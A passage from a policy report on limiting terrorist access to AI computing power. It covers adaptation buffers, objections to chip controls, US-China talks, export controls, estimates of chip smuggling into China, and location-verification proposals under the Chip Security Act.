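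| Actor | No control | Control doubles the price | Control raises the price tenfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | No delay | 0.6 years | 2.0 years |
| Small group, $500,000 | 4.6 years | 5.2 years | 6.6 years |
| Lone individual, $5,000 | 8.6 years | 9.2 years | 10.6 years |

Doubling the price delays every buyer by about seven months. The assumed rate rests on a single company's claim, and the table leaves out the need for skill and secrecy, which would lengthen the wait. Its figures also apply only to groups that train their own models. If a developer publishes the weights of a model with the same capability, or a thief leaks them, the wait ends for anyone who can afford to run it.

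### Adaptation buffers

Toner differs here from many advocates of open models, who argue that restrictions would be draconian and wouldn't work but don't address the danger that would remain. She proposes instead to make the most of the adaptation buffer introduced in Section 1, because while it lasts governments know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it.

For cyberattacks, they could help power and water operators improve their security, get the newest AI models into defensive software, and plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. For biological attacks, they could screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment, expand disease monitoring, and invest in vaccines that work against many viruses. Toner offers these as sketches, since she isn't an expert in either field. Many of these measures would also help against an attacker who didn't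 use AI, or against a natural epidemic.

Bernardi and colleagues sort such measures by when they interrupt an attack. If a criminal uses AI to write deceptive emails to a company's employees, for example, the company could make their contact details harder to find, train staff to recognise the emails, or limit the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones. None of these measures depends on which model the criminal used or where it ran.

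Toner still supports limited efforts to delay wide availability. She values the current delay, in which companies keep new frontier models private and openly available equivalents follow months or years later. She would also lengthen this buffer by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, so that it starts sooner. Some companies already run trials to measure how much their models help people with the steps of making a biological weapon. In 2025, she thought the buffer had already begun for models able to help novices create known pathogens.

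She sees more promise in chip controls aimed at frontier AI. In her view, export controls are useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they could limit how many organisations can assemble hundreds of thousands. Functions built into chips might also help the United States and China verify an agreement about advanced AI.

Toner acknowledges that her approach could fail. If AI advanced so quickly that several new threats arrived within a few years, along with economic disruption and a geopolitical crisis, she would be pessimistic about society's chances. Her approach could also fail against a single threat if the buffer were very short or the defences very hard to build. There would be almost no buffer if someone found a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She still thinks preparing is a better use of effort than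 restricting access.

### The cost of extraordinary powers

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton, develop the objection about liberty in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They were answering the journalist Derek Thompson, who had argued that AI's dangers justify extraordinary government action. They judge how extraordinary an intervention is by how much it restricts people because of harms that haven't happened yet, burdens people who aren't responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking through emergency or executive powers.

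By this standard, chip licensing is fairly mild. It is precautionary and burdens lawful buyers, but a legislature could debate and enact it in the usual way. Kapoor and Narayanan call existing American export controls on chips a modest intervention. They worry more about what a government would do if it found that chip controls hadn't kept dangerous capabilities out of reach. It might restrict open-weight models, then access to hosted ones, then the publication of research or the movement of researchers. They want anyone who proposes extraordinary measures to say in advance where they would stop.

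They point to two earlier attempts to restrict dangerous knowledge. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced a bill whose first version would have made it a crime to distribute any bomb-making information on the internet. Congress eventually passed a narrower version aimed at people who knowingly aided a crime. The US government also restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. It later loosened the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping.

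Both cases involved information, so they are better precedents for controls on model weights than on chips. A government can restrict the sale of large machines without reading anyone's files. That distinction gets weaker as the necessary machines become smaller and more common. Hendrycks and colleagues confine their licences to high-end chips, which protects ordinary computer owners. But their chapter on chips doesn't cover the falling cost of a given capability, or what should happen once a gaming computer is powerful enough to provide it.

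Kapoor and Narayanan prefer resilience, meaning society's capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Governments didn't restrict computers in response to the first internet worms. Instead, software companies paid people to report flaws, tested their products automatically and got better at issuing fixes. Powerful tools for finding flaws have been freely available for years, and defenders have used them well. This history directly challenges the claim that AI favours attackers, though Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that the transition was painful and that schools, hospitals and power grids are still poorly defended.

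It also explains why resilience loses out. Resilience requires money, legislation and cooperation among many agencies, which the US federal government isn't good at, while a president can act alone to restrict a few companies. This also weakens the case for adaptation, because a buffer achieves nothing if governments don't use the time it gives them.

### What holds access back

Nonproliferation supporters' best answer is that a buffer exists only if something delays access. If every developer published each new model on the day it was finished, attackers and defenders would get it at the same time, and defenders usually need longer to act.

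Events in 2026 support the proposal on this point. Anthropic's Mythos model could find serious flaws in widely used software. According to Lawfare, companies such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks used a private version to find and repair flaws in their own products before attackers could exploit them. A few weeks' head start may have been enough for those repairs, but developing vaccines, stocking warehouses and equipping buildings against biological attacks takes far longer. Nobody can recall a published model, and exported chips may be just as hard to recover.

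In the Mythos case, though, defenders got their head start because a company kept its model private, not because anyone had restricted chips. Chip controls can help indirectly, because if fewer organisations can train frontier models, fewer can publish one or have one stolen. Kapoor and Narayanan put the gap between the best models and publicly available ones at a few months at most, so controls that work this way should be judged by how much they lengthen that gap.

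The two sides agree more than their language suggests. Toner takes Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang to want to indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading, but they write that nonproliferation isn't a permanent solution and gives policymakers time to build resilience. Toner also welcomes some delay. She suspects that many other advocates of nonproliferation privately expect it to last only a year or two, and are at least as worried about AI escaping human control as about terrorists. The two sides mainly disagree about whether governments should put most of their effort into extending the delay or into building resilience during it.

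### What American and Chinese researchers propose

Any delay would be short if only one of the two leading AI powers enforced restrictions. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that if the United States guarded its chips like fissile material, China might do the same, since neither country gains from a terrorist attack. Nuclear history is only partly encouraging. According to Hatz, Boudreaux and co-authors argue that the superpowers agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons only once each was vulnerable to the other. An earlier American plan for international control failed because the Soviet Union saw it as a way to preserve American dominance. China has similar reasons to be suspicious about chips, because American export controls target it.

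American and Chinese researchers have discussed terrorist misuse of AI in an unofficial dialogue that the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua University in Beijing have run since 2019. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* presents the views of four participants. One of them, the American Kyle Chan, proposes that the two countries agree on common safeguards against cyber, chemical and biological misuse, so that attackers can't switch to the more permissive country's models. He also suggests that they share information about people who try to misuse AI, including examples of their requests, and set up a hotline in case a group attacks one country and frames the other.

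Michael O'Hanlon, also of Brookings, supports these ideas but expects AI to be harder to regulate than nuclear technology, because computers and biological laboratories lack a large, distinctive physical footprint. Qi Haotian, from the Chinese side, wants cooperation to begin with small technical steps and to avoid broad limits on the spread of AI, because such limits could hold back poorer countries.

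Zheng Lefeng addresses the nuclear comparison most directly. He believes nuclear weapons have been kept from non-state actors by controls on materials, legal duties on states and a shared rejection of nuclear terrorism, but argues that governments can't simply transfer this system to AI, which is cheap, commercial and easy to copy. He wants to restrict access to the most dangerous capabilities and their "enabling inputs", a phrase that could include chips. But he opposes comprehensive denial of technology, and none of the four essays proposes tracking or rationing chips. Safeguards and shared information are easier for the two governments to discuss than chip controls, and they better match how terrorists have actually used AI.

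The US and Chinese governments have taken up some of this. Their first official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, produced no substantive result. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors from obtaining powerful models, as Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026) reports. China's Foreign Ministry confirmed there would be a dialogue, but the official Chinese announcement gave no details of its scope, according to the newsletter aisafetychina.

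In September 2026 the two presidents agreed to hold the next round of talks in November and to create a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Bessent expected the talks to cover checks on advanced models before release and human authority over important decisions, but China's public summary listed neither. As of 17 November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel, what kind of incident would justify an alert, or how either government should respond to one.

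## Export controls on AI chips, and smuggling

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smugglers have still moved hundreds of thousands of them into the country. Unlike the plan in Section 3, these controls have a record, and it is the best evidence of how far a government can control where chips go. However, the known smuggling schemes supplied buyers in China or, in one reported case, Russia, rather than terrorists.

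### Which chips, which countries and which buyers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the export controls on AI chips. Its most recent update, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026. The rule follows an executive order in replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", so AI chips appear in it as "SI semiconductors".

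Whether an exporter needs a licence depends on the chip, the destination and the buyer. The controls mainly cover advanced chips (class 3A090) and the computers built around them (class 4A090), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS rates chips by "total processing performance", which combines the number of operations a chip can do each second with the precision of the numbers it works on.

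Exporters need a licence to send this hardware to countries that BIS lists over national security, missile technology or an American arms embargo. These countries include China and Russia. The November rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusually high risk of diversion. In those five countries, companies headquartered in the United States can still receive chips without a licence if the exporter reports the sale.

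A company whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China needs a licence wherever it takes delivery. The November rule also extends American export controls, for the first time, to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to such companies, according to Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

Exporters can sometimes get a licence to sell controlled chips, and American policy has changed direction several times. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in October 2023. In April 2025 it restricted the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, then lifted the restriction in July. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reports that the Trump administration has since allowed Nvidia to sell China the more powerful H200.

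The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips and controlled exports of some model weights. The rule was much closer to what Hendrycks and colleagues proposed than anything now in force. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally rescinded it in November 2026.

### What the rules say about terrorists

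The restrictions on designated terrorists are much broader than those on China. Under BIS's *§ 744.8 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)*, if a designated terrorist is a party to the deal, a seller needs a licence to export anything covered by the American export regulations, ship it on to another country, or transfer it within a foreign country. BIS reviews applications with a presumption of refusal, and the usual licence exceptions don't apply. Designated drug traffickers and international criminal organisations face the same restrictions.

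Export controls on particular users cover far more than data-centre chips. BIS (2024) described them as a way to monitor even "less-sensitive items", and the law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export Due Diligence Measures Highlighted in BIS Guidance* explains that they can apply to goods that appear on no control list. They could cover an ordinary laptop. This part of the law can't be made much stricter, so its effect depends on whether sellers can recognise a terrorist.

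Sellers screen customers mainly by checking their names. The US Treasury publishes a list of people and organisations under sanctions and tags those designated for terrorism. The International Trade Administration's *Consolidated Screening List* combines this list with others from the Commerce and State Departments, and sellers can search it online. BIS encourages exporters to check it and to research unfamiliar customers.

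In its "Know Your Customer" guidance, BIS also tells sellers to look for red flags, which are signs that the buyer, the destination or the stated use may be false. A seller who notices one must look into it and may not deliberately avoid information. If there are no red flags, the seller can generally take the customer's word.

A list of names can't include an attacker whom no government has identified. It also works poorly against front companies, and Aum Shinrikyo's front companies would probably have passed a check against such a list. In September 2025, BIS issued a rule extending its controls to affiliates of certain listed organisations. It then suspended the rule for a year, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027.

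### What anyone can still buy

Export controls don't apply to an ordinary sale inside the United States, but BIS notes that anyone under American jurisdiction who knowingly gives material support to a designated foreign terrorist organisation commits a crime. This should deter a dealer who sympathises with such a group, but it doesn't help an honest dealer work out who the customer is.

The controls mainly cover data-centre chips. Most consumer graphics cards remain on open sale, although the fastest gaming cards have sometimes exceeded the limits for China. In most of the world outside the listed countries, a company can buy even data-centre chips without an American licence, as long as neither it nor its owner is a restricted party.

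A terrorist group with an unlisted company in one of those places wouldn't need to smuggle chips, because exporting them there isn't prohibited. It would still break the law by concealing who was behind the purchase.

### How many chips reach China

*Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025. The figure appears in an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, but the interview doesn't name the study behind it. The most likely source is *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Its central estimate is 466,000 chips, with a 90 per cent chance that the true number is between 211,000 and 1,086,000.

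Epoch AI also gives its results in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would provide the same computing power. This total is higher than the number of chips, at about 660,000, because many of the smuggled chips were newer and faster than the H100. That would be roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China.

Two earlier estimates, when added together, cover the same two years. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, estimated smuggling in 2024, and an analyst for the newsletter ChinaTalk extended their work to 2025. Epoch AI compares them with its own results:

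| | CNAS and ChinaTalk combined | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2024 | 136,000 | 169,000 |
| Chips, 2025 | 216,000 | 280,000 |
| Chips, both years | 378,000 (191,000 to 1,012,000) | 466,000 (211,000 to 1,086,000) |
| H100-equivalents, both years | 452,000 (194,000 to 1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000 to 1.6 million) |

The yearly figures don't add up exactly because each is the midpoint of a separate simulation. The agreement between the two columns is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed part of its method from CNAS.

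Epoch AI made its estimate in two ways. The first starts from chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted:

smuggled chips ≈ alleged chips × share that really reached China ÷ share of smuggling that has come to light

The allegations add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI discounts the two largest cases, because some of those chips may never have gone to China, and assumes that reports are about 80 per cent accurate overall. Using the middle of each range, these adjustments leave around 153,000. The true total would be about 610,000 if a quarter of all smuggling has come to light, 1.5 million if only a tenth has, and 190,000 if four-fifths has. Epoch AI's full simulation gives similar results, with a central figure of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

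Most of the uncertainty therefore comes from one number that nobody can observe. Epoch AI guessed that it was a quarter, based partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud, which may or may not resemble chip smuggling.

The other method counts sellers inside China and multiplies that count by the number of chips each handles in a year. Reporters for the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times each found 70 to 100 distributors or shops offering restricted chips in 2024. CNAS (2025) found 132 listings on three Chinese online marketplaces, implying a stock of about 100,000 H100s, but calls these data patchy and probably unreliable. Epoch AI's seller-based estimate is about 700,000 H100-equivalents.

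Trade statistics offer a partly independent check on other evidence of smuggling through Malaysia. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Two countries' figures can differ for reasons other than smuggling, but a gap this large fits the other evidence.

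### The known schemes

Feldgoise counts more than ten smuggling schemes that indictments and journalism have revealed. Epoch AI lists twelve. The smallest involved a college student with six chips, while the two largest account for more than four-fifths of the chips on the list.

In the largest alleged smuggling case, the US Justice Department indicted several employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, and arrested one of its executives. Prosecutors allege that the employees sent $2.5 billion worth of servers with Nvidia chips to a company that passed many of them on to China. They also allege that servers worth $510 million reached China in April and May 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the $2.5 billion worth of servers contained about 80,000 chips, but allows for the possibility that only half of that $2.5 billion worth reached China.

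BIS had put a hold on Supermicro's shipments to the buyer long before the indictment made the case public. According to the indictment, the buyer couldn't have stored or used the "massive quantities" of servers it was ordering. A small purchase would not exceed a buyer's capacity in this way. In a much smaller case, involving a company called Hao Global, a plea agreement indicates that 1,776 H100s reached China.

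The second-largest entry on the list concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power. Bloomberg reported that it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia counted about 86,000 at the company's sites. Epoch AI assumes that anywhere from none to all of the missing 50,000 went to China.

### How a seller loses sight of the buyer

Companies that design AI chips often don't sell them directly to users. Feldgoise explains that a chip may pass through a server maker, a distributor and a reseller, and that each sale creates an opportunity for diversion. Each seller may know only the next company in the chain. Most of the chips are also made abroad, where American investigators have more trouble noticing or stopping a diversion.

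A customer's billing address is weak evidence of where its AI chips are. In Nvidia's 2025 financial year, customers with billing addresses in Singapore provided 18 per cent of the company's revenue, but less than 2 per cent of its sales by value went to Singapore, according to company filings cited in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (Caro, 2026). Nvidia said that customers used Singapore to centralise their invoices, which is a common business practice.

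The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tries to track exported chips through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from companies, voluntary disclosures and visits to buyers abroad. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, says in AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that BIS still has no reliable way to know where chips end up. That is the main argument for the Chip Security Act, a bill that would require exporters to verify chips' locations.

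Nvidia makes its own checks. In one case on Epoch AI's list, a broker arranged a $120 million order so large that Nvidia's rules required its staff to inspect the installation in person, but Epoch AI still counts the 2,400 chips as diverted. Officials have criticised Nvidia's efforts. In *NVIDIA's Smuggling Problem Is Getting Worse*, Dent (2026) reported in October that officials had found gaps in the company's checks on customers.

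In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said there was no evidence of any chip diversion and noted that one of the company's newest systems weighed nearly two tonnes. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips. NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that this was the first time he had acknowledged that chips were being smuggled to China. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026).

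*Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Huang said Nvidia had complied with the controls and was strengthening its safeguards. Senators from both parties were unimpressed. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the chairman, Tim Scott, asks whether American companies can be trusted with such technology "without perpetual oversight", and Elizabeth Warren accuses Huang of lying repeatedly to justify sales to China.

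Nvidia may have complied with export controls and smugglers may still have got its chips. Many of a seller's duties depend on what it knows, and a company several sales away from the user may know very little. Caro complains that Nvidia built a business in which it never had to ask about the users. Governments could require it to ask more. The November rule requires exporters and data centres to investigate who owns their customers, but the owners they must look for are those in China and other embargoed countries. A terrorist's front company might have no such owners.

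### Chips from outside the American system

American export controls cover many chips made abroad. Under the foreign direct product rule, the United States claims authority over certain foreign goods because manufacturers used American technology to make them. The November rule also makes it harder for foreign chip factories to show that an advanced chip is not controlled.

Chinese companies, above all Huawei, are the main source of AI chips that Washington can't readily control, but their output is still fairly small. Huawei reportedly made 200,000 Ascend 910B chips in 2024, while Nvidia legally delivered about a million chips to China, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. Most of the Nvidia chips were slower versions made to comply with the export limits, but Chinese developers still wanted them.

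ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has access to the equivalent of 2.8 million H100s, including chips in other countries that its companies use remotely. The world total is about 20 million. China still imports and smuggles chips on this scale, so it probably has few to spare for export, and its government has its own reasons to keep chips from terrorists.

This shortage may not last. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) finds that access to the H200 doesn't seem to have changed China's determination to replace American chips with its own. If China succeeds, keeping chips from terrorists will depend increasingly on Chinese sellers and officials. Even today's limited output is large by a small group's standards, since 120 chips would be less than a thousandth of Huawei's production of the Ascend 910B in 2024.

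### Could a terrorist group use the same leaks?

Smuggling to China shows that chips can get past the controls, but a hunted group might not be able to use the same routes. The Chinese buyers had a lot of money and an open market at home, where selling restricted chips is legal and dealers can advertise online. The reported diversion of more than 8,000 chips to Russia through an Indian pharmaceutical company also supplied a market in a large country. A terrorist group elsewhere would have to find a broker who wouldn't report it. A broker who knew the buyer's identity would risk terrorism charges as well as export charges, and would attract intelligence services' attention.

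But the broker might not know. A group that used an ordinary business as a front would look like any other small customer, and it would need very few chips. Feldgoise says that enforcement broadly aims to detect and disrupt large smuggling rings, and that nobody should expect it to prevent all smuggling. That goal makes sense against a state that wants tens of thousands of chips, but a small group might want only 120. Epoch AI's central estimate implies that smugglers have already moved nearly 4,000 times that many into China.

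Price is a more dependable obstacle. Two of the schemes on Epoch AI's list involved H100s at about $25,000 each, and Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips can sell for one and a half to two times the maker's price. If the three actors from Section 1 spent their whole budgets on chips, they could buy roughly this many:

| Actor | At $25,000 a chip | At twice that price |
|---|---|---|
| Lone individual, $5,000 | None | None |
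| Small group, $500,000 | 20 | 10 |
| Wealthy organisation, $100 million | 4,000 | 2,000 |

A lone individual would be limited to consumer hardware, most of which is sold openly anyway. A small group could buy far fewer chips than it could rent, but even ten chips could run a trained model of the size considered in Section 2, and the group could keep using them for years.

The controls would hamper the wealthy organisation most. At the useful speed assumed in Section 2, 4,000 chips running for a year would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, enough for a training run on the scale of GPT-4 even if black-market prices halved the number of chips it could buy. These figures exclude the cost of the building, electricity and staff. An order for thousands of chips would also be as large as many of the smuggling schemes that investigators and journalists have exposed, and might lead Nvidia to send inspectors.

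Under the formula in Section 3, black-market prices would delay a group that wanted to train its own model by only about four to seven months. But a group whose front company can lawfully order chips in an unrestricted country would pay the normal price, so it would face no such delay.

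## Tracking chips and building limits into them

Smuggling works partly because sellers have no dependable way to check where a chip goes after the sale. Location verification would confirm roughly where a chip is, using functions that many AI chips already have. The US Congress is close to requiring some form of location check on exported chips. A more ambitious design, still mostly a proposal, would add a component that checks what the chip is computing and stops any computation that breaks a rule.

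### Measuring distance by delay

The leading method of location verification depends on the speed of light. A trusted computer in a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a short message and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300,000 kilometres a second, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

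The calculation divides by two because the signal travels out and back. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away. Most of the journey is through optical fibre, where light moves at about two-thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a more realistic limit is 1,000 km.

| Round-trip time | Limit at the speed of light | Limit in fibre |
|---|---|---|
| 2 milliseconds | 300 km | 200 km |
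| 10 milliseconds | 1,500 km | 1,000 km |
| 20 milliseconds | 3,000 km | 2,000 km |
| 50 milliseconds | 7,500 km | 5,000 km |

Suppose an exporter sold a chip to a company in Singapore and wants to know whether the chip is now in Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away. Even at the speed of light, a signal would take more than 17 milliseconds to travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back. If the chip replies to a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, it cannot be in Shenzhen.

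A slow reply proves much less about a chip's location, because busy equipment and indirect cable routes add delay and can make a nearby chip look distant. Landmark servers therefore need to be close to the data centres they check. If several servers query the same chip, it must lie where the circles around those servers overlap.

The server also has to verify which chip replied. Modern AI chips contain a unique secret key that they can use to prove their identity, a process called attestation. The server sends a fresh random number, the chip signs it with its key, and the server checks the signature. A recording of an earlier reply would fail because it would contain the wrong number.

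GPS is poorly suited to locating chips because its signals are too weak to get through the walls of a data centre and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, an early study from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, concluded that timing is much less precise than GPS but precise enough to enforce export controls. Every millisecond of unexplained delay in fibre adds 100 km to the chip's maximum possible distance. Timing may therefore show whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but it can't show whether the chip is in a bank's server room or a sect's in the same city.

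The method is fairly cheap. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) estimates that developing the firmware would cost under $1 million and running the landmark servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At Section 4's price of $25,000 per H100, the higher annual figure would buy 500 chips. Researchers have demonstrated a basic version on H100s, using servers rented from Google.

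A chip can reply only once someone has installed it and connected it to a network, so the method gives little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, which is when smugglers often divert them. US authorities have hidden tracking devices in some suspicious shipments, according to Fortune's *U.S. secretly tracked AI shipments to see if they ended up* (2025), but only in shipments already under investigation. A register of chips would help by showing which ones should have come online months ago but haven't, and those would be worth investigating.

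Someone with physical access to a chip might be able to falsify its replies. Tee and Happel's *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* therefore tests a way to identify chips by their hardware traits instead of a stored key.

### Which methods are good enough

Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen compared the options in a 2026 analysis for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In his interview with Tavenner, Feldgoise describes five categories: physical inspections, inspections of chips mailed in by their owners, video inspections, inventory-management software, and geolocation. Geolocation can use satellites, the networks a chip connects to, or the timing method, which CSET calls ping-based location verification.

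The researchers judged each method by whether it was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and the timing method met all four criteria. None of the others were secure enough, and some were also not verifiable or accurate enough. CSET recommends that BIS at first let companies use any method that meets the four criteria.

The researchers compared the two methods that passed, physical inspections and timing, by simulating more than 10 million scenarios and estimating each method's cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than timing in any scenario. This is strong evidence that timing is the more cost-effective method, though the result depends on the simulation's assumptions. It is weaker evidence of how many chips either method would catch in practice, since the more cost-effective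 method could still miss most smuggling.

CSET acknowledges that the timing method has serious limitations and recommends supplementing it with physical inspections, especially to follow up leads. Location checks would also make smuggling more expensive, because smugglers would have to pay to get around them. Feldgoise says this might deter some smuggling, but it is impossible to know how much.

Avellar and Grunewald assessed many of the same methods and mostly agree with CSET, except about mailing in chips:

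| Method | Meets CSET's four criteria | Effectiveness according to Avellar and Grunewald |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | Yes | High |
| Timing a signal | Yes | High |
| Mailing in a chip | No | High |
| Video inspection | No | Medium |

A mail-in scheme would give an owner a day or two to send particular chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. If the chips arrived on time, they were probably already in the country. Data centres already replace faulty chips, so the extra burden on them would be small. A study of 1,056 data-centre chips found a replacement rate of about 0.45 per cent a year. But embassy staff would need secure storage and enough training to recognise a substitute chip, which helps explain why CSET has less faith in the method's security.

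Physical inspections can fail too. In the Supermicro case described in Section 4, prosecutors allege that the defendants set out non-working replica servers for inspectors to find. Avellar and Grunewald also point to Iraq, where international nuclear inspectors missed a secret weapons programme in the late 1980s partly because they concentrated on the facilities they knew about. They recommend using timing as a continuous check and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. They think private companies would have to do much of this work, because BIS is short of money and uses outdated technology. The Trump administration requested $450 million for the bureau for 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald don't expect that to close the gap.

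### What the Chip Security Act would require

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The bill's original text, published by the House Select Committee on China, covers chips in export classes 3A090 and 3A001.z and the computers that contain them. These are mainly data-centre products. In July the White House's AI Action Plan also called on the government to explore location verification.

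The Act would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. A July 2025 draft that the House Rules Committee posted listed examples, including periodic visits to the buyer's site and periodic certifications by an American company or its subsidiary. The Commerce Department would decide which mechanisms to accept, and one would be enough. The Act could therefore take effect without requiring any chip to respond to electronic location checks.

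Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, compared the original bill with the version that a House committee approved in March 2026. Rehman is not a lawyer, but quotes the provisions at length. The later version gives the government much more time:

| Requirement | May 2025 version | March 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Exported chips must have a security mechanism | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
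| Companies must report suspected diversion or tampering | 180 days after enactment | One year after enactment |
| Commerce must assess stronger mechanisms | One year after enactment | Two years after enactment |
| Commerce requires stronger mechanisms it finds appropriate | Compulsory | Optional, within two years of the assessment |

If the Act became law in December 2026 with the March deadlines, exported chips would need a mechanism by December 2027. Stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory until late 2030, if ever. These are maximum periods, so Commerce could act sooner.

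Rehman also objects that the bill calls for "periodic" inspections rather than random ones. An owner who knows when inspectors will arrive has time to move things. The bill would also allow, but not require, Commerce to keep a record of every exported advanced chip's location and user. That record is probably the most useful part of the bill for investigating a terrorist group, because police who seized a chip could trace it back to a buyer.

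### The path into the 2027 defence bill

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Act by 42 votes to 0 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). Supporters then tried to attach it to the annual defence authorisation bill, which Congress almost always passes. In June 2026 Representative Bill Huizenga drafted an amendment that again gave Commerce one year to require the mechanisms (House Rules Committee, 2026). The House passed its defence bill on 22 July (Ripon Advance, *LaHood's priorities included in House-approved 2027 NDAA*, 2026). In November the Act was still one of three chip bills being considered for the Senate's version.

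On 8 December, the House Rules Committee published the joint text that negotiators had agreed on, *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026). The text includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026), a Swedish summary of reports by the South China Morning Post, Bloomberg and others. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, had agreed to include the act and two other bills on exports to China.

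As of 9 December 2026 the Act was not law. The House Rules Committee was due to consider the defence bill that day, and both chambers still had to hold final votes. Bloomberg expected Congress to approve the export controls within days, but Techkoll noted concern that the bill could become tied up with a temporary government funding measure.

### Whether tracking is feasible

The semiconductor industry has opposed the Act from early on. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade groups called its tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a thorough technical review before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

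Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and former particle physicist who cosponsored the Act, says Nvidia took a different view in private. According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip-Tracking Mandates Are Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), he recalled that the company's representatives said of the idea, "yeah, of course we can do this". They put nothing in writing, and Nvidia didn't respond to MIT Technology Review's requests for comment. Foster has an interest in showing that his bill would work.

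Nvidia's products lend his account some support. In December 2025, The Standard's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* reported that the company had built software that could indicate which country a chip was in, partly by measuring signal delays. That month, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. The company confirmed that the tool could reveal a chip's country, but wouldn't say whether it could prevent smuggling.

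Companies that want to know where their own chips are will install Fleet Intelligence, but it is optional, so smugglers won't. Foster may therefore be right that Nvidia can locate chips, and the industry may also be right that nobody has tested the method on owners who don't want to be found.

The Act partly deals with uncooperative owners. Companies would have to tell BIS whenever a mechanism still failed, after a reasonable time for repairs, to confirm that a chip had not been diverted to a "destination of concern". A chip that stopped replying would therefore cast suspicion on its owner. But chips also stop replying because they break, lose their connection or go into storage, and BIS would have too few staff to follow up many such false alarms.

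### A processor that enforces rules

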